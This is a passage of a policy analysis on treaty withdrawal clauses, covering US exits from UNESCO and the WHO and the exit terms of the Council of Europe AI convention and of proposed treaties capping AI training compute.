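A ban on withdrawal may not keep members in. The Soviet Union and eight of its allies left the WHO around 1950, although the WHO's constitution gave them no right to. UNESCO's members responded to similar walkouts by adding an exit clause. Helfer notes that the United States introduced the amendment, and the country has since used the clause three times.

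Economists have questioned the idea that an easy exit permits deeper terms. *International Agreements, Economic Sovereignty and Exit*, a CESifo working paper, models cooperation in which the depth of an agreement affects how likely a country is to leave. When exit is possible, it is best to start with shallower cooperation, though never so shallow that no country would want to leave. This is compatible with most of Helfer's argument, since more countries may join because of an exit clause and still have a reason to ask less of each other.

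Countries also differ in how much they value being able to leave. Meyer (2010), in *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law*, argues that a state that expects to grow stronger gives something up by agreeing to terms that are hard to leave, because it could get a better deal later. Such a state will often ask for an easier exit or a larger share of the benefits before it joins.

### Evidence on notice periods

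If governments think about exit in this way, their treaties should reflect it. Koremenos (2016), in *(Re)discovering the continent*, argues that they do, and that states fit even the procedural details of a treaty to the problem they want to solve. In her random sample of agreements registered with the UN, the typical agreement has a withdrawal clause. It also has an end date, which lets members renegotiate without anyone having to withdraw. Over 80 percent of the economic agreements have an end date, but only just over half of the environmental ones do.

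Notice periods vary too. *Exit Clauses* (Huysmans and Crombez, 2016) reports that more than half of the agreements Koremenos studied depart from the Vienna Convention's default of twelve months.

An earlier study, *Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau, 2010), examined 86 agreements, 24 of them environmental. It found longer notice periods where members had more to gain by cheating while the others complied. We would expect this from the example above, since B needs the most protection when A is most tempted to leave.

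In *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences*, Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger (2020) found that states were more likely to sign environmental agreements with relatively long notice periods for withdrawal. They used data on 619 agreements and on the states that signed them, mainly between 2004 and 2014. The finding is encouraging for anyone who wants a treaty to be hard to leave quickly, but few agreements had such long periods, and a signature shows only that a government intends to join.

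Peacock and colleagues also found that a state was more likely to sign an agreement if it had already signed others with the same type of withdrawal clause. They suggest this is because the same officials advise on successive treaties and come to prefer familiar wording. Governments may therefore choose exit terms less carefully than Koremenos's account implies.

### How often states leave, and why

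The political scientists Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas have used mostly news reports to collect data on exits from international organisations. Their paper *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (2026) summarises the results, which they published as a book in 2025. They count 488 exits since 1914, including cases where an organisation suspended a member. Of these, 387 were withdrawals, or between three and four a year across all countries and more than 500 organisations. Helfer's count is much higher, at 1,547 withdrawals between 1945 and 2004, because it covers multilateral treaties, most of which do not create an organisation.

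Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas conclude that withdrawal is not becoming more common, but their count stops in 2022, before the latest American exits. In January 2026 President Trump ordered the government to leave 66 bodies. Only a handful of these are among the roughly 90 formal intergovernmental organisations the United States belongs to, so the order would add far fewer than 66 withdrawals to the count.

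In their account, withdrawal is usually a late move in a negotiation. A country becomes more likely to leave as its preferences diverge from other members', because it is unhappier with the organisation and less able to change it from within. A country losing power relative to others is also more likely to leave, since its bargaining position will only get worse. Together with Meyer's argument, this suggests that rising states ask for easy exits and declining states use them. The two scholars found no systematic link between withdrawal and populism or nationalism, because many nationalist governments stay in the organisations they criticise.

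Diverging preferences explain the American exits fairly well, since the United States has moved away from most other countries on human rights, arms control and climate policy. But this drift is too slow to explain why the country cancelled one WHO withdrawal in 2021 and announced another four years later, which changes of president explain much better.

By one estimate, governments carry out only about 10 percent of their threats to leave. In 2018 the first Trump administration gave notice that it would leave the Universal Postal Union, which sets the terms on which countries deliver each other's mail. It negotiated lower costs for the United States, particularly compared with China, and cancelled the notice before the notice period ended. Whether this was the opportunism that Helfer warns about or successful bargaining depends on whether one thinks the old rates were fair. The notice period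 gave both sides a deadline for reaching a deal and allowed the United States to stay once they had reached one.

A country can't keep repeating threats to leave, because the other members eventually stop believing them. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas also find that exit alone rarely brings deep change. UNESCO's history after 1984 fits this finding, since most of the management reforms came years after the American exit, under a new Director-General, though Helfer cites that exit as a case of leaving to gain influence.

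Many countries that leave later return. The two scholars put the share at 40 percent in a 2024 article and at about half in 2026. Both figures probably understate how many will eventually return, because the countries that left most recently have had the least time to do so.

### Do organisations survive?

In that earlier article, *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (2024), von Borzyskowski and Vabulas followed 532 organisations from 1909 to 2014. They counted an organisation as dead if it had fewer than three members, closed its secretariat or went ten years without a full meeting. By that standard, 136 died. They then tested whether an organisation was more likely to die in the year after a member announced its withdrawal, controlling for its size, region and purpose and for the two world wars.

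An average withdrawal made no clear difference to whether an organisation died, and neither did the number of members leaving in the same year. The estimate for founding members implies that a founder's departure made death in the following year about five times as likely, although the margin of error runs from roughly 1.4 times to 20 times. Founders may also leave because an organisation is already failing. The United States and Brazil, both founders of the International Tin Council, did not renew their membership in 1982, when demand for tin was falling. The council failed to hold up the price of tin and died in 1990, and its members could hardly have saved it by staying.

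The most surprising result is that the departure of an economically powerful member was associated with a lower risk of death for the organisation. The paper's suggested explanation is that the remaining members unite, or carry out reforms to win the powerful state back. But the estimate implies almost no risk at all, which usually means that there were no deaths to count. Probably no organisation in the data died in the year after a powerful member announced its exit, though five of the 51 that lost one died eventually. The result therefore doesn't show that losing a powerful member is good for an organisation.

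They also found that organisations lasted longer if the departing state later returned. This finding is partly circular, because a state can only return to an organisation that still exists.

The two results give opposite predictions for US exits from UNESCO and the WHO, because the United States is economically powerful but was also a founder of both. The US record suggests that organisations survive its exits. It announced withdrawals from 12 organisations between 1919 and 2011, none of which died, and it rejoined six.

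Survival is a low standard, though, as the study acknowledges. An organisation can keep its secretariat and annual meetings while doing very little. The study also dates each withdrawal from its announcement, partly on the grounds that a departing member must keep paying its dues until it leaves, but the United States often hasn't done so. In 2011 it stopped paying UNESCO without announcing a withdrawal. This cost the agency more than a fifth of its assessed income, but it would not count as an exit in the study's data.

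Whether an exit seems to have weakened an organisation can depend on when one looks, as the UN Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO), which promotes industry in poorer countries, shows. When the United States left in 1996, UNIDO lost a quarter of its budget. It cut staff and reorganised, and Britain and Germany decided to stay because of those reforms. Denmark and Switzerland promised substantial extra money. The 2024 article presents this as a case of the remaining members banding together. But Britain left in 2012 and eight more countries, including France, had left by 2017, so the reforms of the 1990s were evidently no longer enough to keep members from leaving.

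Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find that one exit does not usually lead to others, and they treat UNIDO as an exception. But they also find that departures are more likely to spread when the first country to leave is powerful. Britain and Singapore followed the United States out of UNESCO in the 1980s, and Argentina gave notice to the WHO two months after Washington did. All three had complaints of their own, so it is hard to say how many would have left anyway.

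### What leaving does to a country's reputation

Helfer expects a lawful withdrawal to do relatively little harm to a country's reputation, because a government that follows the agreed procedure and explains itself shows some respect for the rules. He makes an exception for politically prominent exits, such as leaving a major organisation, which may do more lasting damage than breaking a single promise.

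*Damaged Relations* (Schmidt 2023) used data on all treaties registered with the UN to test whether leaving a treaty reduces a state's later cooperation with the other members. The effect was modest, with those members ratifying 7.9 percent fewer agreements with the departing state over the next seven years than they otherwise would have.

The harm falls on the departing state's relations with the treaty's other members, which experienced the exit directly. Schmidt uses this to explain why countries react so differently to a withdrawal that all of them can see. If he is right, leaving an organisation with nearly 200 members should do more harm than leaving a treaty with one partner, because far more governments experience the exit directly.

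A state's withdrawal may also help the treaty it leaves. Schmidt (2024) argues in *Treaty withdrawal and the development of international law* that the remaining members tend to reform the treaty to keep cooperating, while negotiations with the departing state on other subjects become harder. The WHO's history since 2025 fits both claims. Its members have raised their dues and adopted the Pandemic Agreement, and the United States has voted against their declaration on pandemics at the UN.

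Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas ask whether the WHO's members could have reached such a broad and binding agreement if the United States had still been taking part, and answer "possibly not". This is speculation, as their wording suggests. Agreement is easier without the country that objects most, but the result doesn't bind that country, where a pandemic can start or spread as easily as anywhere else.

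### The five episodes compared

The American cases are too few for statistical analysis, but they differ in useful ways. The budget shares in the table are percentages of different totals, because UNESCO and the WHO receive voluntary contributions as well as dues.

| Episode | Exit terms | US budget share | Time out | Return | Lasting effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO, 1984–2003 | Notice takes effect at the end of the following year | 25% of the regular budget | 18 years 9 months | October 2003 | A budget about 27% smaller in real terms by 1987 |
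| UNESCO, 2011–2026 | The same, but US law stopped payment first | 22% of the regular budget in 2011; about 8% of the total in 2025 | 4 years 6 months, with another exit due on 31 December 2026 | July 2023 | A $619 million debt, and less reliance on US money |
| WHO, 2020–2021 | No exit clause; a special US right to leave with one year's notice and payment of dues | The largest traditional donor, mostly through voluntary contributions | None | Not needed, because the US cancelled its notice | Nine months of disrupted funding |
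| WHO, 2025–2026 | The same | 22% of dues; about 18% of the whole budget | Since January 2026, by the US account | None | The loss of between a fifth and a quarter of staff posts, and higher dues for other members |
| ABM Treaty, 2002 | Six months' notice under a supreme-interests clause | No budget | More than 24 years | None | The end of the treaty and of all limits on missile defences |

The length of the notice period explains little about how much an exit weakens what is left behind. UNESCO had a year's notice and still had to make deep cuts after 1984. Only the WHO's notice period in 2020 clearly changed an outcome, because a US election fell within it.

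### Losing money and losing a partner

Dependence on a single large payer did the most harm to UNESCO and the WHO. The damage began when the money stopped, often well before any exit. UNESCO's cuts after American payments stopped in 2011 were about as deep as those after the 1984 exit, while the 2018 exit cost it no current income. The WHO lost American money before formal notice in 2020, and again within weeks of the second notice in 2025.

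An exit clause offers little protection against the loss of a member's funding. It can require a state to pay until the day it leaves, as UNESCO's does, but neither UNESCO nor the WHO can do much more to a member in arrears than take away its vote. Spreading the cost among more members has worked better. Cottiero and Haggard describe UNESCO as having openly tried to protect itself against "America risk", and the agency plans no immediate layoffs in response to the US exit in December 2026. The WHO had barely begun to spread its costs when it lost US funding again.

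Losing a key participant can do more harm than losing a key funder, but only where the arrangement depends on what that participant does. The ABM Treaty is the clearest case, because each side limited its missile defences only on condition that the other did the same.

An arrangement with more members can fail for the same reason. Australia mined 30 percent of the world's bauxite, or aluminium ore, when it announced in 1991 that it would leave the International Bauxite Association. The association existed to coordinate producers, so it had little purpose without the largest one. It lost several other important members and much of its funding, and then dissolved. The International Coffee Organization faced a similar danger in 1986, when the United States, which bought a quarter of the world's coffee imports, considered leaving. Export quotas would have been hard to enforce if the biggest customer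 could ignore them.

Most of UNESCO's work does not depend on the United States in this way. It can list heritage sites and train teachers elsewhere without American participation, as long as someone pays for it. The WHO falls in between. Other donors could in principle replace its American money, but they could not replace information about outbreaks in the United States or the work of American laboratories on influenza.

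### The cost of repeated reversals

The harm from repeatedly leaving and returning is the hardest to measure. A return helps an organisation in the short run, since it brings back dues and a chance of collecting old debts. UNESCO's members wanted the United States back badly enough in 2023 to suspend some of their rules. But a member that may leave again is less useful to the others than one that will stay, because they can safely spend its money on short projects but would be unwise to hire permanent staff with it.

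The dates of US exits from and returns to UNESCO allow a rough estimate of m, the share of time that a country that leaves and rejoins spends as a member. Let x be the chance that it leaves in any year of membership, and r the chance that it returns in any year outside. Over a long period, exits and returns must balance, so m × x = (1 − m) × r, which gives m = r/(x + r).

The first exit, on 31 December 1984, and the one due on 31 December 2026 are exactly 42 years apart. The United States will have spent about 18.7 of those years as a member and 23.3 outside. Counting the exit due in 2026, it left twice during those years of membership, so x is 2/18.7, or about 10.7 percent a year. It returned twice, so r is 2/23.3, or about 8.6 percent a year. The long-run share is then 0.086/(0.107 + 0.086), or about 45 percent.

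This illustration rests on a tiny sample and can't predict what the United States will do. Starting the count in November 1946, when the country joined UNESCO, adds 38 years of unbroken membership and one more exit, which lowers the exit rate to 5.3 percent and raises the long-run share to 62 percent. The formula also assumes that both rates stay constant, but in practice they depend heavily on who is president.

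The formula does help to separate two ways of keeping a country in. On the 42-year figures, either halving the exit rate or doubling the return rate would raise the long-run share of time spent as a member from 45 to 62 percent. Doubling the return rate would shorten each absence, but the country would leave about once every 15 years, compared with about once every 30 if the exit rate were halved. An organisation that needs to plan ahead should therefore prefer a lower exit rate.

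The United States also paid UNESCO for only part of its membership. It owed dues for all 18.7 years as a member but paid nothing for 2011 to 2018. After it returned in 2023, the waiver allowed it to pay for only a little over two years. It was therefore a paying member for at most nine and a half of the 42 years, less than a quarter.

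## Exit terms in existing and proposed AI agreements

Governments have so far made one broad, binding treaty on AI, and it is not yet in force. Most of their other joint commitments on AI are non-binding. The strictest exit terms are in treaties that private researchers have drafted and no government has adopted.

### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. Parties must make sure public authorities use AI in ways consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and must also address the risks from private companies' AI.

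Article 35 of the text published by the Council of Europe (2024) allows a party to leave at any time, without giving reasons, by notifying the organisation's Secretary General. The exit takes effect on the first day of the month after three full months have passed. Notice given on 31 January therefore takes effect on 1 May, but notice given a day later takes effect on 1 June. The notice period is three to four months, at most a third of the Vienna Convention's default.

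A party can also loosen some of its obligations without leaving. Each party declares whether it will apply the convention's principles directly to private companies or take "other appropriate measures" to deal with the risks they create, and it can change this declaration at any time. Norway has chosen to apply the principles directly and Ukraine to take other measures, according to Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database. A government under pressure from its AI industry could switch from direct application to other measures. It has little room for other exceptions, because the convention forbids all reservations except one for federal states.

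The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from members of the Council of Europe. Only the European Union, which is not a member, has ratified it so far, on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The convention therefore needs four more ratifications, at least three of them from member states. Even if all four arrived before the end of December 2026, it would not take effect until 1 April 2027.

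Some accounts greatly overstate the number of signatories to the convention. AlgeriaTech's *Why This Treaty Is Different from Everything Before It* reports more than 50, in addition to the EU's member states. The Council of Europe (2026) put the total at 21, including the EU, when Albania signed in June 2026, and the Dutch database still listed 21 in October.

The United States signed the treaty on the first day, under President Biden, but has not ratified it, so it has no membership to withdraw from. Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention, a state that has signed a treaty subject to ratification has a duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose until it makes clear that it does not intend to join. A letter would be enough to end this duty, and no notice period would apply.

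If the United States ratified the convention and later left, it could probably return without much trouble. The convention has no rule on return, but it is open to the non-European countries that helped draft it, including the United States. A country that had joined by invitation might need a new invitation, which requires the unanimous consent of the parties.

A short notice period does little harm in this convention, because leaving it would not give a country a head start in AI. The convention does not cover national defence. Parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, and it mostly excludes research on systems that are not yet available for use. A party could therefore train a far more powerful model than anyone else's without breaking the convention. If a party left, its own residents would lose the most, because they would have one less legal protection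 against misuse of AI.

### Commitments without exit terms

The AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, are non-binding. So are UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI and the G7's Hiroshima Process, which produced guidance for AI developers. A government can stop taking part in any of them without warning the other participants, and a later government can rejoin just as easily.

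The arrangements between the United States and China are of the same kind. During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The next exchange was due by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

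The two governments use different names for the dialogue. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), from ChinaTechNews, quotes both announcements. The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using President Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence, while the Chinese State Council calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported the White House's statement that the two leaders had agreed on the new term, but Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) also kept the old one. The difference hardly matters for a series of talks, but it could matter a great deal in a treaty, because the White House uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, whereas people who want to ban superintelligence mean systems far more capable than humans.

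The September summit produced no binding agreement on AI. Mills (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, quotes US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer as saying there were "no specific new AI developments". Mills also writes that the two sides would discuss the incident channel, although both governments announced that they had agreed to establish it.

Trump and Xi went a little further in Shenzhen in November, when they agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how this will work. The published wording of the September arrangements includes no notice period or exit clause, and a future president could end the dialogue by not sending anyone.

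### A compute cap with six months' notice

Researchers have gone further than governments and drafted treaties that would limit AI development itself. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) presents an early draft, which Miotti wrote with Akash Wasil. It would ban any AI system that takes more than 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP) to develop. These are the individual arithmetic steps a computer performs, and their number is a rough measure of the computing power used to develop a model. The draft would also ban human-level AI however little computation it needed. The parties would review the limit at least once a year in Geneva.

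Article XIII of the draft contains a supreme-interests clause that closely follows the ABM Treaty's, including the six months' notice. The departing party sends its statement of the extraordinary events only to the depositary, the UN Secretary-General, whereas the NPT, one of the draft's models, requires it to notify every other party and the Security Council.

The treaty would enter into force 60 days after the second ratification. Needing only two countries makes it easier to launch but also fragile. If one of them withdrew before anyone else joined, no other country would be bound by the limit.

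The clause also does nothing about the departing country's computer chips, so the country would keep them all. The other parties would know roughly what it had, because each party has to report where its large concentrations of advanced hardware are. Suppose the country owns 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each able to perform about 990 trillion operations a second, and runs them at half their maximum speed. Together they would perform about 5 × 10^18 operations a second and could reach the treaty's limit of 10^24 operations roughly 56 hours after the country left. Nobody knows how much computation a really dangerous system would need, and it could be far more than this.

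### Article XV of the MIRI draft

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) try to solve this problem by making a departing country give up its chips. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which believes that superintelligence built with present methods would probably lead to human extinction. Under their proposal, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, the same ceiling as in the 2023 draft. This is low by current standards, since the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 used about four times as much. MIRI's *Summary* mentions an estimate that developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 FLOP as of 2025.

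The draft would require parties to move any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) into monitored facilities. On the assumptions in the last example, 16 chips would need about four years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so secret training below the cut-off would be slow unless somebody combined many small clusters.

Article XV sets out how a country would leave:

- The agreement has unlimited duration, where Finke would begin with a fixed period.
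- A party may withdraw under a supreme-interests clause with the same test as the ABM Treaty's.
- It gives 12 months' notice to the Coalition Technical Body, which runs the inspections.
- During those 12 months it helps the inspectors and the agreement's Executive Council to certify that it will be unable to develop or deploy dangerous AI after it leaves.
- It hands over its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment to control outside its territory that the Council approves, or makes them permanently unusable.
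- After it leaves, other countries may still take "Protective Actions" against it if there is credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence.

Article XII defines these actions. Except in emergencies, countries would first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, they could sabotage a project through cyberattacks, seize chips or bomb the facilities. They would have to publish their reasons and the conditions under which they would stop, and the Executive Council would review whether the action was necessary and proportionate.

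Scher and colleagues give two main reasons for such demanding terms. If one country left to race towards superintelligence, others might follow, so the agreement "needs barriers to withdrawal". And a country that had verifiably given up its hardware would be less likely to face an attack. MIRI adds that departing members would be an "outsized risk", because the coalition would include the countries with most of the world's AI hardware.

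The 12-month period has precedents. The Outer Space Treaty requires a year's notice, although the Chemical Weapons Convention, with the same supreme-interests wording, requires only 90 days. The paper acknowledges that its other demands go beyond anything readily found in earlier withdrawal clauses. As a precedent for continued pressure after an exit, it cites North Korea, which the Security Council sanctioned after its 2006 nuclear test even though it had withdrawn from the NPT. The paper also acknowledges that the sanctions did not stop North Korea. The precedent is weaker still for the United States and China, the two countries that matter most here, because both can veto Security Council sanctions.

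They list harder barriers that governments could add:

- American and Chinese officials could agree to install switches that let either country permanently disable the other's chips.
- New chips could require regular approval from several countries to keep working.
- Governments could keep important hardware in third countries, which could confiscate it if the owner withdrew.

These measures would not depend on the departing country's cooperation, but each would also give a rival the means to shut down part of a country's economy during an unrelated dispute.

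A country that followed Article XV would leave with less AI capacity than it had as a member. It might still want to leave, perhaps to escape inspections or limits on research, but to race it would have to keep its chips, in breach of the agreement. The clause may therefore be most useful as a warning to the other countries, which would see within months whether the hardware was moving. This is an advantage over the 2023 draft, under which a country could honour every exit term and then start training.

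### Gaps in the draft

The Executive Council would at first consist only of the United States and China, and it would decide by consensus. Article XV does not suspend a member's vote after it gives notice of withdrawal, so a departing United States could apparently still block a decision on where its own chips should go, or veto a surprise inspection of its own facilities. China could refuse to accept the certification, but it could not make the Council act. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version that accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, handled this better because its 15-member council could approve inspections by majority vote.

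Smaller countries have a different problem under the later version, because the United States and China could change the obligations of every other party. Amendments take effect once the Council agrees on them, whereas the earlier MIRI draft let any party block one. A country that could not accept a change could leave only by surrendering its chips. India raised a similar worry about the WHO constitution in 1946.

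Funding could also be a weak point. The earlier draft would fund its agency through assessed contributions, on a scale derived from the UN's. Neither version of Article XV has a rule for unpaid contributions. If the United States stopped paying after giving notice, as it did with the WHO, the inspectors would lose funding during the year when they had to supervise the removal of American chips.

It is also doubtful whether the agreement could make an attack on a former member lawful. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter and says that superintelligence may justify pre-emptive action. Article 51 refers to cases where "an armed attack occurs", and lawyers have long disputed how far it allows a state to strike first. The Charter also overrides other treaties that conflict with it. Agreeing to Article XII might weaken a country's later complaint, but probably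 would not settle the legal question.

In the notes to the earlier version, *If Anyone Builds It* describes the drafters as "not policymakers" and not well versed in international law. One of them has since conceded to a critic that he has little confidence in the specific withdrawal terms and expects governments to negotiate them heavily.

### Would a great power sign?

Critics doubt that a superpower would give an international body control over its most important technology, on terms that make the decision almost impossible to reverse. The Soviet Union rejected an American plan to put atomic energy under international control after the Second World War, and governments today are hardly more trusting. A president would also have to persuade domestic opponents and the companies that stand to lose, and some might call the plan a Chinese attempt to slow America down. Some critics think this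 resistance is the larger obstacle, because the American government and the leading companies believe they are ahead and want to stay there.

The drafters reply that the critics compare membership with the wrong alternative. The drafters assume that some world leaders are already seriously worried about superintelligence and that the coalition is keeping AI hardware away from outsiders. A country could then join and use chips to run existing AI models, or stay out and have neither the chips nor any assurance that the coalition would leave its projects alone. MIRI would add other benefits for members, such as technical help for poorer countries, and penalties for outsiders, such as bans on importing their AI services.

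The coalition could probably enforce this choice on most countries, because few companies make the necessary equipment. American companies design most AI chips, and TSMC of Taiwan manufactures almost all of them. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the smallest circuits, while three Korean and American companies dominate the market for the fast memory the chips need. Chips also wear out and become obsolete, so a country cut off from new ones would fall further behind each year.

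The argument is much weaker for the United States, which would be one of the countries controlling access to chips. To punish an American withdrawal, China would need Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea to stop supplying the United States, an important security partner. It would also have to replace the American chip designers. Punishing China would be far easier, because it still cannot reproduce the whole supply chain. The threat of losing chips would therefore deter a Chinese withdrawal more than an American one, and Chinese negotiators would surely notice this.

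The prospect that China would leave too might keep the United States in the agreement. If both governments believed that a race would end in disaster, neither would expect to gain by starting one. But that belief would have to survive changes of government, and an administration that did not share it could decide that the agreement itself had jeopardised the country's supreme interests. Access to chips can make membership more attractive, especially for smaller countries, but the effect of the exit terms in Washington would still depend heavily on how dangerous the president thought a race would be.

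Scher and colleagues at MIRI accept that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist, but answer that policies often lack support until a crisis or a shift in public opinion suddenly creates it. They also describe a gradual route. The two governments would begin with a joint declaration on responsible AI, building on their 2024 agreement to restrict AI's control over nuclear weapons. They would then set up secure communication channels and tell each other about major training runs, then test ways to verify limits, and finally negotiate a treaty. The incident channel announced in September 2026 resembles an early step on this route, but neither government has announced a commitment to the later steps.

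**Exit terms of AI agreements and drafts, as of December 2026**

| Text | Status | Ground for leaving | Notice period | Duties and exposure on leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | Not in force, with one of the five ratifications it needs; signed but not ratified by the US | None required | Three to four months | None specified |
| OECD, UNESCO and G7 commitments | Non-binding | None required | None | None |
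| US–China dialogue and incident channel | Announced in September 2026; non-binding | None required | None | None |
| Compute-cap treaty (Miotti) | Draft from 2023 | The party decides that its supreme interests are in jeopardy, and describes the events | Six months | None; the country keeps its chips |
| MIRI agreement (Scher and colleagues) | Draft from 2025 | The party decides that its supreme interests are in jeopardy | 12 months | Certification, loss of large chip clusters and chip-making equipment, and possible Protective Actions |

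## Designing exit terms for limits on AI development

An agreement that limits AI development has to let governments leave without letting one of them get ahead while the others still observe the limits. The 2023 compute-cap draft requires six months' notice of withdrawal, the MIRI draft requires twelve months, and Finke recommends four. The right notice period depends on whom it is supposed to protect.

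### A fixed term or unlimited duration

Finke assumes an agreement between the NATO countries and China that caps the computing power used to train any one AI model. In this scenario, some non-members have a limited ability to build frontier AI. No member can switch off another's chips, so members comply mainly to protect their reputations.

Finke judges possible conditions for raising the cap by four criteria, in this order of importance:

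- **Accuracy:** the condition should track the real level of risk, even if companies or governments try to manipulate it.
- **Sovereignty:** members should keep a plausible way out in case their view of AI changes.
- **Verifiability:** everyone should be able to tell whether the condition holds.
- **Precedent:** similar conditions should have worked in earlier agreements.

A fixed time limit is easy to verify and has good precedents, but it may expire before the risks have fallen. A test of progress in AI safety and of society's readiness would track the risks more accurately, but nobody yet knows how to write a good one.

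Finke therefore combines them. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap. The conditions would have to address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. If the members still disagreed after five years, they could extend the agreement for another two years or let it end.

A government that dislikes a five-year agreement can wait for it to expire, which does less damage than leaving early. But Finke also warns that AI companies that expected no renewal could spend the last year or two preparing to race, and that anyone who wanted the limits to end would know exactly when to lobby. A five-year term also always includes an American presidential election, so the president who decides on renewal may not be the one who signed.

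An agreement of unlimited duration has no such deadline, but it can still collapse. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) makes this point about Plan A, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In it, the United States and China put AI chips under joint control, pause AI development at the level of the best human experts in the mid-2030s, and spend several years making more advanced AI safe. The post warns that an agreement that did nothing for fifty years would probably fall apart, as New START and the Iran nuclear deal did much sooner, and says the work should take a decade or two at most. This favours Finke's approach, which gives members a task to finish and a date for reviewing it.

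### Whether to allow withdrawal at all

Finke would let a member withdraw early in extraordinary circumstances, mainly because an outsider might catch up. If no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause. Finke bases this argument on the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited warships, and on the controversies over withdrawals from the ABM Treaty and the NPT.

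The Washington Naval Treaty is weak evidence for a ban on leaving. It held its members for about 14 years, but after that any of them could end it on two years' notice without giving a reason, and Japan did. It better supports a long minimum period followed by an easy exit. A ban might also fail, as the WHO's did when the Soviet bloc left, or encourage members to cheat secretly.

Finke's condition might also hold at first and fail later. A coalition of the kind MIRI proposes might keep outsiders behind for a time by controlling the supply of chips. But Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that dangerous capabilities may need less computing power over time, which would put them within reach of more actors. Members without an exit clause would then have to observe the cap while outsiders caught up. A five-year term would at least limit how long they were bound.

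### Why Finke recommends four months

Finke derives the notice period from the time a country outside the agreement would need to build a data centre once it had enough chips for a training run at the cap. The fastest planned construction time for a gigawatt-scale data centre is 12 months, but the fastest completed frontier facility took about four. If a member gave four months' notice on the day construction began, it would be free of the cap at about the time the outsider could start training.

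Four months is therefore a maximum notice period, meant to protect a member that needs to leave quickly. Finke does not consider how much warning the remaining members need if one of their own wants to race. The calculation also assumes that members can't prevent or predict an outsider's build-up. If they tracked chips closely, they would have advance warning and could accept a longer notice period.

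### Gan's model of a secret breakout

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), by the economist Li Gan, models how long a leading country would have to respond if a follower secretly resumed AI development while still in an agreement to pause it. In the model, both countries continue safety research during the pause, and the follower is six months behind the leader. That gap is close to Finke's estimate that China is about seven months behind the United States.

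The first step is to work out the follower's breakout time, which in this model is how long it needs to catch up with the paused leader. At the start, 81 percent of the follower's progress comes from techniques that spread from the leader, and the rest from its own research. As the follower gets closer, it has less left to learn from the leader, so it slows down. Catching up takes 12 months, twice its original lag.

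Both countries also keep adding chips during the pause. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, which doubles research capacity every year. A follower that starts cheating in month 12 of the pause needs 8.61 months to catch up, and one that starts in month 24 needs 5.74. The leader's visible lead stays the same throughout the pause, but by month 24 its response window has shrunk by more than half.

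Gan's payoffs can be used to estimate how much monitoring would deter cheating. Each country gets 2.5 if both keep to the pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that breaks out successfully gets 3.2, but if inspectors catch it in time, the other side restarts and the cheater gets only 1.0. If q is the chance of catching it in time, the expected payoff from cheating is q × 1.0 + (1 − q) × 3.2. Cheating stops being worthwhile when this is no more than 2.5, which requires q to be at least 0.7/2.2, or about 32 percent.

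If inspectors detect a secret programme at an average rate of m per month, the chance that they find it within w months is 1 − e^(−mw). A chance of at least 32 percent requires m × w to be at least 0.383. A shorter window therefore requires a higher detection rate, which costs more.

The last step is to find how much monitoring the countries would accept. Each gains 1.5 from a mutual pause compared with a race, and monitoring reduces that gain by 27 × m, where m is the number of detections a month. Neither will accept a rate above 1.5/27, or 0.0556 detections a month. At that rate, inspectors need 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months, to have a 32 percent chance of detecting cheating, and this period is the critical response window. The follower's catch-up time falls to 6.89 months in month 18.9 of the pause. After that, the countries would no longer agree to enough monitoring to deter cheating.

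### How far to trust the model

Gan calls the numbers illustrative. The payoffs and monitoring costs are invented, and the six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time come from an example by the AI Futures Project. The model also assumes that:

- the pause is due to last 36 months;
- inspectors never report a false violation;
- the leader can restart immediately once they report a real one;
- the time available to answer a breakout by the leader stays at 12 months;
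- being overtaken during the pause is a decisive loss.

The last assumption is questionable. In Gan's own simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day passes the paused leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the most advanced level first.

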